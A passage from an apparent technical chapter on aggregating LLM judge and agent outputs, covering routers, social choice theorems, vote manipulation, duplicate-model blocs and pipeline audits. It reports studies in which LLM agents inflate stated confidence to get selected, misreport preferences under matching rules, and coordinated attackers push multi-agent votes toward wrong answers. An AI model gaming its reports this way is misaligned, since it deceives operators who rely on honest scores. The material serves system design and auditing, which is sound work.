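Maryanskyy and colleagues point out that a selector can compare finished drafts, whereas a router has to predict which model will do well. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and err independently. At least one is right in 96% of cases, so a perfect selector would reach 96%. A router that can't predict from the query which model will fail stays at 80%. The router costs less, though, because it calls one model instead of two.

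A router's choice affects the result only when the models would answer differently. If two models would give the same answer to 85% of queries, the choice can matter for only the other 15%. To measure this figure, a designer has to send a sample of queries to every model, because ordinary logs don't contain the answers of the models that the router passed over. The description of the rule also has to include the setting that trades cost against quality, because changing it can move a large share of queries from one model to another.

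In longer tasks, a model called an *orchestrator* makes this kind of choice at every step. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four types of system, for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. The orchestrator accounted for a substantial majority of the failures, and the agents that carried out the steps for 32.4%. Orchestrators may fail more often because they act at every step, not because they are worse at their job than the other agents. An orchestrator that chooses well 95% of the time, independently at each step, gets through a 20-step task without a bad choice only 36% of the time.

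Zhu and colleagues also measured how undecided an orchestrator is. If it picks agent *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 when it is certain and 2.81 when seven agents are equally likely. They modelled how this number changes during a task, using 679 tasks and a team of seven agents. In their model, uncertainty falls as the orchestrator works out what the task needs, but it also rises slowly as messages pile up in the text that the orchestrator has to read. Models that reason at length often did badly in this role despite doing well on isolated tasks, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the reasoning crowding out other information. A model's scores on ordinary benchmarks are therefore weak grounds for putting it in charge of choosing the others.

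## Misreporting, duplicate voters and control of the agenda

A judge can gain influence by reporting scores that differ from its real assessment. Running several copies of a model gives it extra votes, and a script that decides which answers to compare first can determine the winner without voting. The effect of each depends on the aggregation rule, and two theorems from social choice theory limit how well any rule can prevent them.

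### One judge changes its scores

In the earlier example, judge A scores answers X, Y and Z 10, 3 and 6, while judges B and C both give 4, 6 and 5. X wins under the mean. Suppose judge B instead reports 0, 10 and 5 to help Y, the answer it scored highest. The means become 4.67, 6.33 and 5.33, so Y wins. Raising only Y's score from 6 to 10 would also have been enough, since Y would then beat X by 19 points to 18.

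After B's change, judge A can no longer make X win, but it ranks Z above Y and can make Z win with 20 points by giving X, Y and Z scores of 10, 0 and 10. If all three judges give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, the mean just counts first choices and Y wins. A then gains nothing from its habit of using more of the scale, but the scores no longer show how much better one answer is than another.

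The table shows what one judge can achieve under each rule if the other two report honestly.

| Rule | Winner with honest scores | What one judge can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | X | B or C can make Y win |
| Mean after standardising | Y | A can at most force a tie between Y and Z |
| Median | Y | Nothing |
| Number of first choices | Y | Nothing |
| Highest minimum | Z | A can make X win, and B or C can make Y win |

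Under the median, the answer that B and C score highest already wins, and A cannot change any median because B's and C's scores match. Standardising cancels B's exaggeration, because 0, 10, 5 and 4, 6, 5 standardise to the same three values. The highest minimum is the easiest rule to exploit here. A can make X win just by giving Z a 0, and B can make Y win by giving X and Z a 0. If A gives 0 to Y and Z while B gives 0 to X and Z, all three answers tie with a minimum of 0.

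### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn several rankings into one. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, states it for a finite panel of at least two judges and for at least three answers. Each judge ranks all the answers without ties. The rule must accept every possible combination of rankings and always return a ranking without ties.

A rule meets *unanimity* if it ranks X above Y whenever every judge does. It meets *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if its order of X and Y depends only on how each judge orders those two, not on where they place Z. The theorem shows that only dictatorships meet both conditions. A dictatorship returns one particular judge's ranking, whatever the other judges' rankings are. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) gives a version that allows ties, in which the dictator's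 strict preferences always prevail but the rule can order answers that the dictator ranks equally.

Familiar rules avoid a dictator by breaking one of the conditions. The Borda count breaks independence. Of the nine agents in the earlier example, four ranked the answers X, Z, Y, three ranked them Y, Z, X and two ranked them Z, Y, X. Z finishes ahead of X by 11 points to 8. If the four agents that ranked X first moved Z to last place, X would finish ahead of Z by 8 to 7, although no agent would have changed its order of X and Z. The move would give those four agents a worse result, because Y, their last choice, would win with 12 points. Pairwise majority voting meets unanimity and independence, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

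The argument that a dictator must follow depends on pivotal voters. Mossel (2009) describes the main step, from a proof by Salvador Barberà, in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*. Independence lets us treat the result as three separate votes, on X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. Unanimity means each vote can go either way, so on each vote some judge is pivotal for at least one combination of the others' votes.

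Suppose judge 1 is pivotal on X against Y, and a different judge, 2, is pivotal on Y against Z. Any order of X and Y is compatible with any order of Y and Z, so we can choose rankings that make both judges pivotal at once. Judge 1 can swap X and Y while keeping Z at the top or bottom of its ranking, and judge 2 can swap Y and Z while keeping X at the top or bottom. Neither swap affects the vote between Z and X. If Z beats X, the two judges can create a cycle by making X beat Y and Y beat Z. If X beats Z, they can create the opposite cycle.

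The rule must always return a ranking, so this can't happen. The same judge must therefore be pivotal on all three votes, and no other judge can ever be pivotal. By unanimity, the result follows that judge's ranking.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that pick a single winner from submitted rankings. A judge *manipulates* such a rule if it submits a false ranking and gets a winner it prefers to the one its true ranking would have produced. Under the theorem, as stated in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), every deterministic, onto, non-dictatorial rule with at least three alternatives can be manipulated on some combination of rankings. A rule is *deterministic* if the same rankings always produce the same winner, *onto* if every alternative wins on at least one combination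 of rankings, and *dictatorial* if one judge's first choice always wins.

Arrow's theorem helps to explain why. Suppose that under some rule no judge can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, and that X wins. If a judge changes its ranking without moving any answer from below X to above it, X must still win. Suppose W won instead. If the old ranking has W above X, a judge whose true ranking is the old one would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking has X above W, so does the new one, and a judge whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict the assumption that no judge can gain from a false ranking.

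We can then use the rule to build a complete ranking by moving two answers at a time to the top of every ballot and checking which one wins. That ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so one judge dictates it, and that judge's first choice always wins.

Both theorems apply only when there are at least three possible answers. With two, a majority vote among an odd number of judges treats every judge alike, and no judge can gain by voting against its own preference.

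### Dictators, scores and actual manipulation

Neither theorem implies that an ordinary panel has a hidden dictator. Under Arrow's theorem, a rule without a dictator must break one of the other conditions, as Borda does. A dictator also has far more power than an influential component, because it fixes the entire ranking even when all the others rank the answers the opposite way. GPT-5.4 Thinking nearly always matched its panel in the office benchmark, but it was not a dictator in this sense because the other two judges could outvote it.

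Rules that use the size of scores, such as the mean, fall outside Arrow's conditions because their results don't depend on rankings alone. If judge A had given X, Y and Z scores of 6, 4 and 5 instead of 10, 3 and 6, its ranking would have been the same, but Y would have won under the mean with 16 points to X's 14. The mean has no dictator, it always returns an order (possibly with ties), and its order of X and Y depends only on the scores for X and Y. These properties are only an advantage if a 7 means roughly the same thing from every judge. Standardising the scores to make them comparable removes this independence, because a judge's standardised score for X also depends on its scores for Y and Z.

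Using scores doesn't rule out manipulation. Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to any deterministic procedure, whatever kind of ballot it uses. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single judge dictates the result, some judge has no ballot that is best for it regardless of what the others submit.

But a rule that voters could manipulate may never be manipulated in practice. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, point out that the theorem gives little information about how often voters have a reason to misreport, or how hard it is to recognise those opportunities. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, partly answer the first question for rules that differ from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of cases. If all voters rank the options at random, the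 chance that someone could gain by misreporting is at least one divided by a polynomial in the number of voters, the number of options and 1/ε. Such opportunities therefore can't become exponentially rare as a panel grows, though they can still be uncommon.

### Rules that almost meet Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that something goes wrong on at least one combination of rankings. Nine judges ranking three answers can produce 6⁹ combinations, about ten million, so a designer might accept a rule that fails on one of them.

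Gil Kalai showed in 2002 that rules of one broad class must be close to a dictatorship if they rarely produce cycles. Mossel restates the result for three answers and judges who choose their rankings independently and at random. If a rule meets independence, is equally likely to rank either of any two answers above the other, and produces a cycle with probability less than ε, it differs from some dictatorship in less than *K*ε of cases. (A rule that always reverses one judge's ranking counts as a dictatorship here.) The constant *K* doesn't depend on the number of judges, so adding judges doesn't weaken this bound.

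When nine judges rank three answers at random, pairwise majority voting produces a cycle about 7.8% of the time. A different rule follows judge 1 on each pair of answers unless all eight other judges disagree. They overrule judge 1 on a given pair only once in 256 cases, so this rule is close to a dictatorship and produces cycles at most 1.2% of the time.

Mossel removed the requirement that either of two answers is equally likely to come first, and extended the result to any number of answers. For three answers, suppose that a rule meets independence, ranks each answer above each other one with probability at least ε, and differs from every dictatorship in at least a fraction ε of cases. The probability of a cycle is then at least some δ that depends on ε alone. Mossel's formula is

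δ = exp( −*C* / ε²¹ ),

where *C* is a constant. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is −*C* × 10²¹, so the formula proves that cycles can't vanish but gives no useful estimate of how common they are. Mossel expected the true δ to be a fixed power of ε, and *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) later proved a tight version. Mossel also mentions a related result about rules under which no voter has much influence and either of two answers is equally likely to come first. Among these, majority voting has the fewest cycles.

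These results depend heavily on the assumption that rankings are random. Judges who respond to the quality of the answers tend to agree, so cycles should be rarer on a real panel. Mossel's result extends to some other distributions, but only those in which each ranking is as likely as its exact reverse, and competent judges would not produce such a distribution.

Similar results hold for tasks other than ranking. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) studies groups that vote separately on whether each pair of items belongs together. The results can be inconsistent. For example, the group might match item 1 with item 2 and item 2 with item 3, but not item 1 with item 3. Any rule that is nearly always consistent either gives the same reply nearly every time or is close to a rule that gives each member of some fixed set of voters a veto over every match. A system that groups equivalent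 answers by majority vote will therefore probably produce some inconsistent groupings, unless it instead gives particular judges a veto.

### When the median resists misreporting

Suppose three judges grade an answer from 0 to 10, and each may misreport to bring the panel's grade closer to its true grade. The true grades are 5, 6 and 9, so the median is 6 if all three report truthfully. The judge with 9 cannot raise the median, because reporting 10 leaves it at 6 and reporting less than 6 lowers it. The other two judges cannot bring the median closer to their own grades either. Under the mean, the judge with 9 can raise the result from 6.67 to 7 by reporting 10.

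Hervé Moulin published the general result in 1980. It requires *single-peaked* preferences, which means that each judge has a favourite point on a line and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. If the rule takes the median of the reported favourites, no judge can gain by misreporting. This still holds if the designer adds fixed votes. With three judges grading from 0 to 10, two fixed votes of 0 make the median equal the lowest of the judges' grades, and two fixed votes of 10 make it equal the highest. Moulin showed that every rule that uses only the judges' favourite points, treats the judges alike and resists misreporting is a median of this kind.

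When the rule chooses the answer with the highest median score, however, a judge can change the winner by misreporting its score for one answer. Suppose one judge gives X 9 and Y 5, another gives X 7 and Y 8, and a third gives X 4 and Y 6. X wins with a median of 7 to Y's 6. If the second judge, which rates Y higher, lowers its score for X to 0, the median for X falls to 4 and Y wins. The median was safe in the example with judges A, B and C only because B and C happened to agree.

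Moulin's result can apply to a choice among several answers if the answers can be ordered so that every judge's preferences are single-peaked. The order X, Z, Y works for judges A, B and C, because A likes X best, B and C like Y best, and all three put Z second. The median of their favourites is Y. But if each of three answers is some judge's last choice, no order works, because an answer between two others cannot be the last choice of a judge with single-peaked preferences. Three competing diagnoses of a software bug, for example, have no natural order that all judges would share.

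### Choosing the order of comparisons

Some systems find a winner by comparing two answers, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. Livson and colleagues use a standard set of three rankings, with the answers renamed here, to show how majorities can form a cycle.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | Y | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | X |
| Third choice | Z | X | Y |

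X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The order of the comparisons then determines the winner.

| First comparison | Survivor | Next opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Y | Y |

In a cycle of this kind, the answer that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner. The order could also favor one model by accident. If the software compares drafts in the order they arrive, the slowest model wins every such cycle.

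A judge that is given the order of comparisons can misreport its preferences to get an outcome it ranks higher. When X is compared with Y first and every judge votes truthfully, Z wins, which is judge 1's last choice. If judge 1 votes for Y instead of X, its first choice, Y beats X and then Z, and judge 1 gets its second choice.

An answer that beats each of the others wins in any order, so choosing the order of comparisons can change the result only when there is no such answer. With three judges ranking three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers often reverses a language model judge's verdict, so a script that arranges the answers can influence the result even without a cycle.

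Control over which answers are compared can matter as much as control over their order. Suppose three of five judges prefer X to Y, so X wins under the Borda count by 3 points to 2. The model that wrote Y then submits a second, slightly worse version, which every judge ranks just below Y. X now gets 6 points and Y gets 7, so Y wins even though every judge still ranks X and Y in the same order. Under plurality voting, submitting near-identical answers can have the opposite effect, because they split their supporters' votes.

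### Adding copies of a model

Blocs can form by accident when different models make the same mistakes, but the easiest way to create one is to add copies of one model. Judges A, B and C choose Y by two first choices to one. With two extra copies of A, X wins by three to two. X also wins by median score, because its scores become 10, 10, 10, 4 and 4, with a median of 10. With only one extra copy, X and Y tie on first choices, and the winner by median score depends on how the software calculates the median of four scores. X wins if it averages the two middle scores, and Z wins if it takes the lower of them.

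One response is to limit the total weight of each group of copies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, do this in a system published in September 2026 that weights agents by their reputation. If a group has *m* agents running the same model, and the largest weight of any one of them is *p*, the group's total weight can be at most

*p* × [ 1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1) ].

Three equal copies therefore count as at most 1.11 agents, and ten copies as 1.32. The cap slows the growth of a group's weight but doesn't stop it, so 59 copies would outweigh two independent agents of equal weight.

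Under this cap, three copies of A have 1.11 votes for X against 2 for Y, so Y wins again. But if the system also treats B and C as copies of one model, their two votes count as 1.06, and X wins. The result depends on which agents are grouped together, so whoever maintains the list of groups can influence it too. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry of agents provides this list. An operator who registers copies under different names would avoid the cap. Grouping by model also misses blocs of different models, such as the pairs from different companies whose errors overlapped most in Kohli's study.

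In the main experiments, up to three of ten agents tried to push the group towards wrong answers. Some attackers coordinated their answers, and others behaved well for 30 tasks to build a reputation before attacking. The table gives average accuracy over 112 combinations of attack, attackers and team. EigenTrust and Beta are older reputation systems.

| | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
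|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| Beta | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

Three attackers among ten agents did a lot of damage when all votes counted equally, especially on programming tasks. One likely reason is that honest agents write programs that differ in structure, while coordinated attackers can all submit the same program and form the largest group.

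The results are weak evidence of the cap's own effect, because no test removes only the cap. MiniRep also has a small language model check every answer before the vote, whereas the other methods use that model's assessments only to update reputations afterwards. The early check could explain much of the gain in mathematics. The attackers took over existing agents instead of adding new copies, so the experiment didn't test the problem the cap most directly addresses.

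### Do models exploit such openings?

The clearest evidence that language models misreport concerns the confidence they state rather than the votes they cast. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that pass on only the contributions from the agents that report the most confidence. They held each agent's contribution and evidence fixed, then asked the agent for its confidence again under different rewards. Agents rewarded for being selected reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they did in response to a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff.

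A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues explain that such penalties fall short because selection brings a fixed benefit *b*, while the penalty for exaggerating by an amount *d* is η*d*², where η sets its strength. An agent that can cross the cutoff by exaggerating therefore gains whenever *b* > η*d*². If the agent is 0.05 below the cutoff and η is 1, any benefit above 0.0025 makes exaggerating worthwhile.

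Zhou and colleagues' remedy cancels the benefit of selection and charges each agent for the value of whatever it displaces. Suppose two agents compete for one place and estimate that their contributions have a 70% and a 60% chance of being useful. If the second agent reports 80% and takes the place, it pays 0.7 for displacing the first and earns 0.6 on average, so it loses 0.1. They prove that honest reporting is the best strategy, as long as the system has the exact value of selection to each agent and can check a random sample of results.

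When agents could see the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the penalty alone and 0.8% under the full scheme. Under a simpler scheme, which keeps the penalty and cancels the benefit but has no charge for displacement, 2.1% crossed it. The simpler scheme selected exactly the right agents in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for the full scheme.

This matters for any panel that weights votes by stated confidence, like the committee of Qwen3.5, Mistral Small 4 and DeepSeek-R1 described earlier. However, the agents in the experiment were told what they would earn, so it doesn't show that a judge with no stake in the result would inflate its confidence.

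Agents also seem to react to the rules of assignment procedures, which match participants with places according to their stated preferences. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly told the truth under two procedures that do not reward lying, but some misreported under two that can. One of these was the Boston mechanism, which gives each place to people who ranked it first before considering anyone else. The other was a variant of a procedure that does not reward lying, and agents who tried to exploit it by misreporting often ended up worse off.

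Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published a benchmark in June 2026 to test whether models misreport their preferences when they vote. Each test gives a model its true ranking of three to five options, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the rule for breaking ties. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and records which ones would produce a winner that ranks higher in the model's true ranking than the winner under an honest ballot. The 600 elections cover plurality, Borda, approval, runoff and pairwise majority voting. The model can gain by misreporting in only half of them, so the benchmark also measures how often it misreports when it has nothing to gain. The prompt has four versions, which tell the model either to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to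 act as an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports no results for language models, and none seem to have appeared since, so its figures are only reference points. A voter who submits a random valid ballot gets a better winner in 22.0% of the elections that can be manipulated. The rate ranges from 12.8% under Borda to 29.9% under the runoff.

A voter who understands the rule doesn't choose at random, so those percentages don't show how hard a rule is to exploit. Holliday and colleagues measured the difficulty by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own preferences but only partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as which candidate beats which in pairwise votes. It could submit any ranking, including the honest one.

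Even small networks easily learned to exploit Borda. The runoff was much more resistant, although a voter with full information could still gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The two least manipulable methods overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which both choose the candidate that beats every other candidate in pairwise comparisons, if there is one. Otherwise, Minimax picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, while Split Cycle discards the narrowest defeat in each cycle. Stable Voting, a related method, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters can tie on a pair of candidates, which gives one vote more power.

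These networks were not language models, and Holliday and colleagues trained them to vote strategically while everyone else voted honestly. The networks learned from example elections in which the researchers had marked the best rankings to submit. The experiment shows that a system can learn to misreport profitably from such examples, but not that it would do so from rewards alone. A developer who trains an agent on whether its own proposal wins a vote might still create similar behaviour unintentionally.

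### Misreporting and bias

A judge that scores answers 0, 10 and 5 may be scoring strategically to change the winner, or it may normally use the scale that way. Judge A's wide range of scores decided the result under the mean, even though those scores weren't strategic. A judge that unintentionally underrates answers from rival companies can have the same effect as one that deliberately marks them down.

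One way to distinguish bias from strategy is to keep the answers fixed and change what the judge knows about the rule, the other votes or the rewards. A biased judge's scores should stay roughly the same, while a strategic judge should change its scores when the change would benefit it. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and their neutral request also accounted for ordinary variation between runs. A judge that sees only the answers and a rubric has little information to base a strategy on, although training could still have given it a habit that happens to help it under the rule.

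Remedies such as medians, range checks and caps on groups treat a set of scores the same way whether the scores are strategic or sincere. Charging agents for displacing others changes only the behaviour of agents that respond to rewards, so it would not correct a judge that sincerely overrates long answers.

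## Auditing a pipeline and choosing its rule

An audit compares the influence each component has with the influence its designer intended. It needs the aggregation code, a log of real cases and, for some questions, correct answers. The steps work best in this order:

1. Write down who should decide, and why. For example, two of three judges must approve an answer, but the safety judge can block it alone because a harmful answer does more damage than a missing one.
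2. Log every component's raw output, together with the vote or score that the software took from it.
3. Recompute the results under two or three other rules.
4. Flip or replace one component's output at a time and rerun the aggregation code.
5. Run the components again with the shared text they would see in use, such as a summary or a retrieved web page.
6. Report which cases changed and which components were pivotal in them.

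The written statement of intent comes before the counts because it helps auditors interpret them. Without it, they would struggle to tell whether a judge that blocks 18 answers on its own is doing its job or exceeding it. Auditors who have already seen the counts may also be tempted to decide that they intended that result.

### Logs that can explain a change

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show why an audit needs a complete log. They had two models judge which of two answers followed an instruction better, then rebut each other for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model, debated one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last.

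The debate may have caused this gain, but so may the way the software handled unreadable verdicts. It recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and kept the previous verdict if a later one was unreadable. If the small model often broke the format in the first round, its measured accuracy in that round would have been too low, and some of the gain would only reflect more readable verdicts in later rounds. The researchers had not stored the raw responses, so they could not check this without repeating the experiment.

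Yang and colleagues therefore recommend storing the raw responses, whether the software could read each one, and every intermediate vote. Recording the model version, the full prompt and the order of the answers is also useful, because a later test has to hold them constant.

### One audit of 100 cases

Suppose a new panel of three judges votes by majority on whether to publish a chatbot's answers. In a log of 100 cases, all three agree in 70, and one judge dissents in each of the other 30.

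| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents alone | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Of these, rejections | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Agrees with the panel | 96 | 94 | 80 |
| Pivotal under majority vote | 26 | 24 | 10 |

A is pivotal when B or C dissents alone, which happens in 6 + 20 = 26 cases. B is pivotal in 4 + 20 = 24 cases and C in 4 + 6 = 10. Replacing C could therefore change at most ten results, even if the new model reversed every one of C's votes.

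If the designer switched to a more cautious rule, under which any judge can reject an answer, the result would change in every case where one judge rejected and the other two outvoted it. There are 1 + 2 + 18 = 21 such cases. C, the judge with the least influence under majority voting, would decide 18 of them by its lone rejection.

If 50 of the 70 unanimous verdicts are approvals, the panel publishes 71 answers under majority voting, 50 if any one judge can reject an answer, and 80 if rejection requires all three. When any judge can reject, C's vote decides the result whenever A and B both approve. That happens in 68 cases, so replacing C could change up to 68 results, compared with ten under majority voting. An auditor therefore has to repeat the replacement tests for each rule under consideration.

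The counts don't show whether C is right, so people should label the 21 answers. Suppose 6 deserved rejection and C rejected all 6. The any-reject rule would then correct 6 errors and create 15, so it would be worth using only if publishing a bad answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as withholding a good one. The designer could also keep the majority rule and have a person review the answers that only C rejects, which is 18 in every 100.

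When the pipeline is in use, the judges might also see a summary of the conversation. The audit should run all 100 cases again with the real summary, and once more with a neutral sentence in its place. The neutral run is needed because Hu and Qu found that even a message with no verdict can change a panel's results. If the neutral sentence changes 3 results and the summary changes 14, the summary's content probably accounts for most of the difference. The model that writes the summary would then affect more results than any change to C's votes could under majority voting.

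Some changes will be noise. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) ran each of three judges three times at temperature zero. All three runs agreed on 86.6% to 98.8% of items, depending on the judge and the question. Noise matters most on close votes, where one altered verdict can change the result. Shu repeated 15 individual judgments from cases with a one-vote margin, making five calls for each, and the verdict varied in 3.

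### Replacing a judge without changing anything else

*AURA-Eval* tests whether AI agents act safely when an ordinary task carries a risk. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each action as safe or unsafe. Some of the tested models come from the same companies as the judges. For four such models, Shang and colleagues replaced the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 250 samples per model. The share of actions the panel labelled safe fell by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval for each change included zero. The gap between the leading models and the weaker open ones was at least 12.9 points, so favouritism towards a company's own models can't explain the gap.

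This is good evidence about the ranking, but more results may have changed than the change in the rate shows. A fall of 2.0 points among 250 samples is a net change of five results. Five results could have changed, or 20 could have changed in one direction and 15 in the other. An audit of influence has to count the changes in both directions.

A test for favouritism must also account for differences in answer quality. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. On this measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased towards itself (16.0 percentage points) and Yi slightly biased against itself (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's the worst, so a completely fair judge would have produced a similar pattern. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same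 family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points.

When judges compare two answers, the audit should present each pair in both orders. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order, and the two choices are independent, it reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge in this study reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, which random error can't explain, so it must often have chosen by position. Awuni and colleagues counted such reversals as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

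### What each rule tolerates and invites

The table can help a designer choose which rules to recompute and which failures to look for first.

| Rule | Who tends to gain influence | Failure it tolerates | Failure it invites | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Judges that agree with one another | One erratic judge in three | A bloc outvotes a correct dissenter | Label the split cases and compare the judges' errors |
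| Any judge can reject | The judge that rejects most | Misses by the other judges | Too many wrongful rejections | Count each judge's lone rejections |
| Mean score | The judge whose scores vary most | Small random errors | One extreme score picks the winner | Recompute with the median |
| Standardise, then average | Judges whose scores rise and fall together | Judges that use the scale differently | Tiny differences count as large ones | Rerun the judges and see whether the winner changes |
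| Median score | Judges that give matching scores | One failed judge in three | The panel ignores a justified warning | Read the cases in which one score is far from the rest |
| Lowest score | The harshest judge | One inflated score | One faulty low score blocks a good answer | Count how often each judge gives the lowest score |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | Overconfident judges | Hesitant judges that guess | A confident error outvotes correct judges | Compare stated confidence with accuracy |
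| Weights learned from labels | Judges that match the people who labelled | Lasting differences in accuracy | The weights no longer fit after a model update | Check accuracy on new labels after each update |
| Discussion, then a vote | Confident agents and the author of any shared text | A slip that another agent notices | A unanimous wrong answer | Record votes before and after the discussion |
| Synthesizer | The synthesizer and the most persuasive draft | One weak draft | The synthesizer passes over a correct draft | Swap the synthesizer and keep the drafts |
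| Router | The router and whoever sets its cost limit | A weak model that it rarely picks | A wrong choice that no other output contradicts | Send a sample of queries to every model |

With three judges, majority voting tolerates one erratic judge only when the other two are right. Judges can also be wrong together, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, so the labelled sample should include some unanimous cases.

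### How many judges, and which ones

Shang and colleagues checked their choice of panel against 243 items with agreed human labels. They compared their original five judges with all ten possible panels of three. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and counts a tie as a failure to give the right label.

| | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Right, out of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
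| All five judges | 17 | 76.5% | 173 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 78.4% | 181 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 74.7% | 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0 | 74.1% | 180 |

They chose the panel with GPT-5.4, which had fewer ties than the panel with GPT-4o and was unanimous on more items (122 versus 108). The smaller panel was right about as often as the five-judge panel and costs less, which supports dropping two of the five judges. The comparison doesn't show that a panel is more accurate than Gemini alone. On the safety question alone, however, Claude Opus was the best single judge at 77.4%, compared with 73.8% for Gemini and 78.6% for the five-judge panel.

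GPT-4o was the least accurate of the five judges on its own, at 63.0%, yet it belonged to the most accurate panel of three. Picking the three judges with the highest individual accuracy would have left it out. How much a judge adds to a panel depends on which errors the other members make, as Li, Yu and Li also found when they swapped weaker judges into larger panels.

Disagreement within a panel can also show which verdicts to doubt. When all five judges agreed, they were right on 97.7% of items. When they disagreed on the safety question, the panel's verdict was right in only 29 of 46 cases (63.0%). A system could accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person. But three judges are more likely to all agree than five, so a three-judge panel's unanimous verdicts may be right less often.

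Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, turn the choice of members into a calculation. They use labelled cases to predict the correct label from the panel's outputs, and measure the average squared error of the prediction. The gain from adding judge *j* to panel *S* is

error of *S* − error of *S* with *j* added.

The method repeatedly adds the judge with the largest gain and stops when no remaining judge's gain exceeds a set threshold, usually 0.005. A judge that adds nothing to the current panel is a *copy*, even if it comes from another company. A *complement* improves predictions overall. A *specialist* helps on one kind of case, such as answers written to fool a judge, and the system calls it only for those.

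On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes many such traps, the method was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 calls per case. The best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and the full panel of seven was right 66.9% of the time. The full panel did badly partly because this version looked up the exact combination of seven verdicts, and about 400 labelled cases are too few to estimate all 128 combinations. When Zhu and colleagues combined all seven judges with a simpler learned formula, the error was 0.180, slightly below the 0.188 of their own method, but the formula needed twice as many calls.

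The best choice differed in other settings. On chatbot preferences and summaries, the method kept one judge because adding others didn't help. On hard mathematics and a benchmark for reward models, calling every judge gave clearly lower error than the smaller panel. These results support testing whether another judge helps on the intended task, rather than fixing a panel size in advance.

They also tested copies directly by adding four exact duplicates of one judge. Their method ignored the duplicates. A method that weights each judge by its estimated reliability counted them as new evidence, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Weighting judges by estimated reliability therefore doesn't protect a panel from a bloc.

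### Whether to keep weaker judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against dropping judges just because they are inaccurate. In theory, this is right. If a designer knew exactly how every combination of votes relates to the correct answer, an extra judge could never make the best prediction worse, because the designer could ignore it. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is useful. Its log-odds weight is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the best rule counts its "yes" as evidence for "no", which makes it exactly as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time.

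A plain majority vote can't do this and counts the bad votes. Li also found that smaller panels did better when there was no final correction based on labelled cases. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, 38 judges weighted by their accuracy were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the three most accurate.

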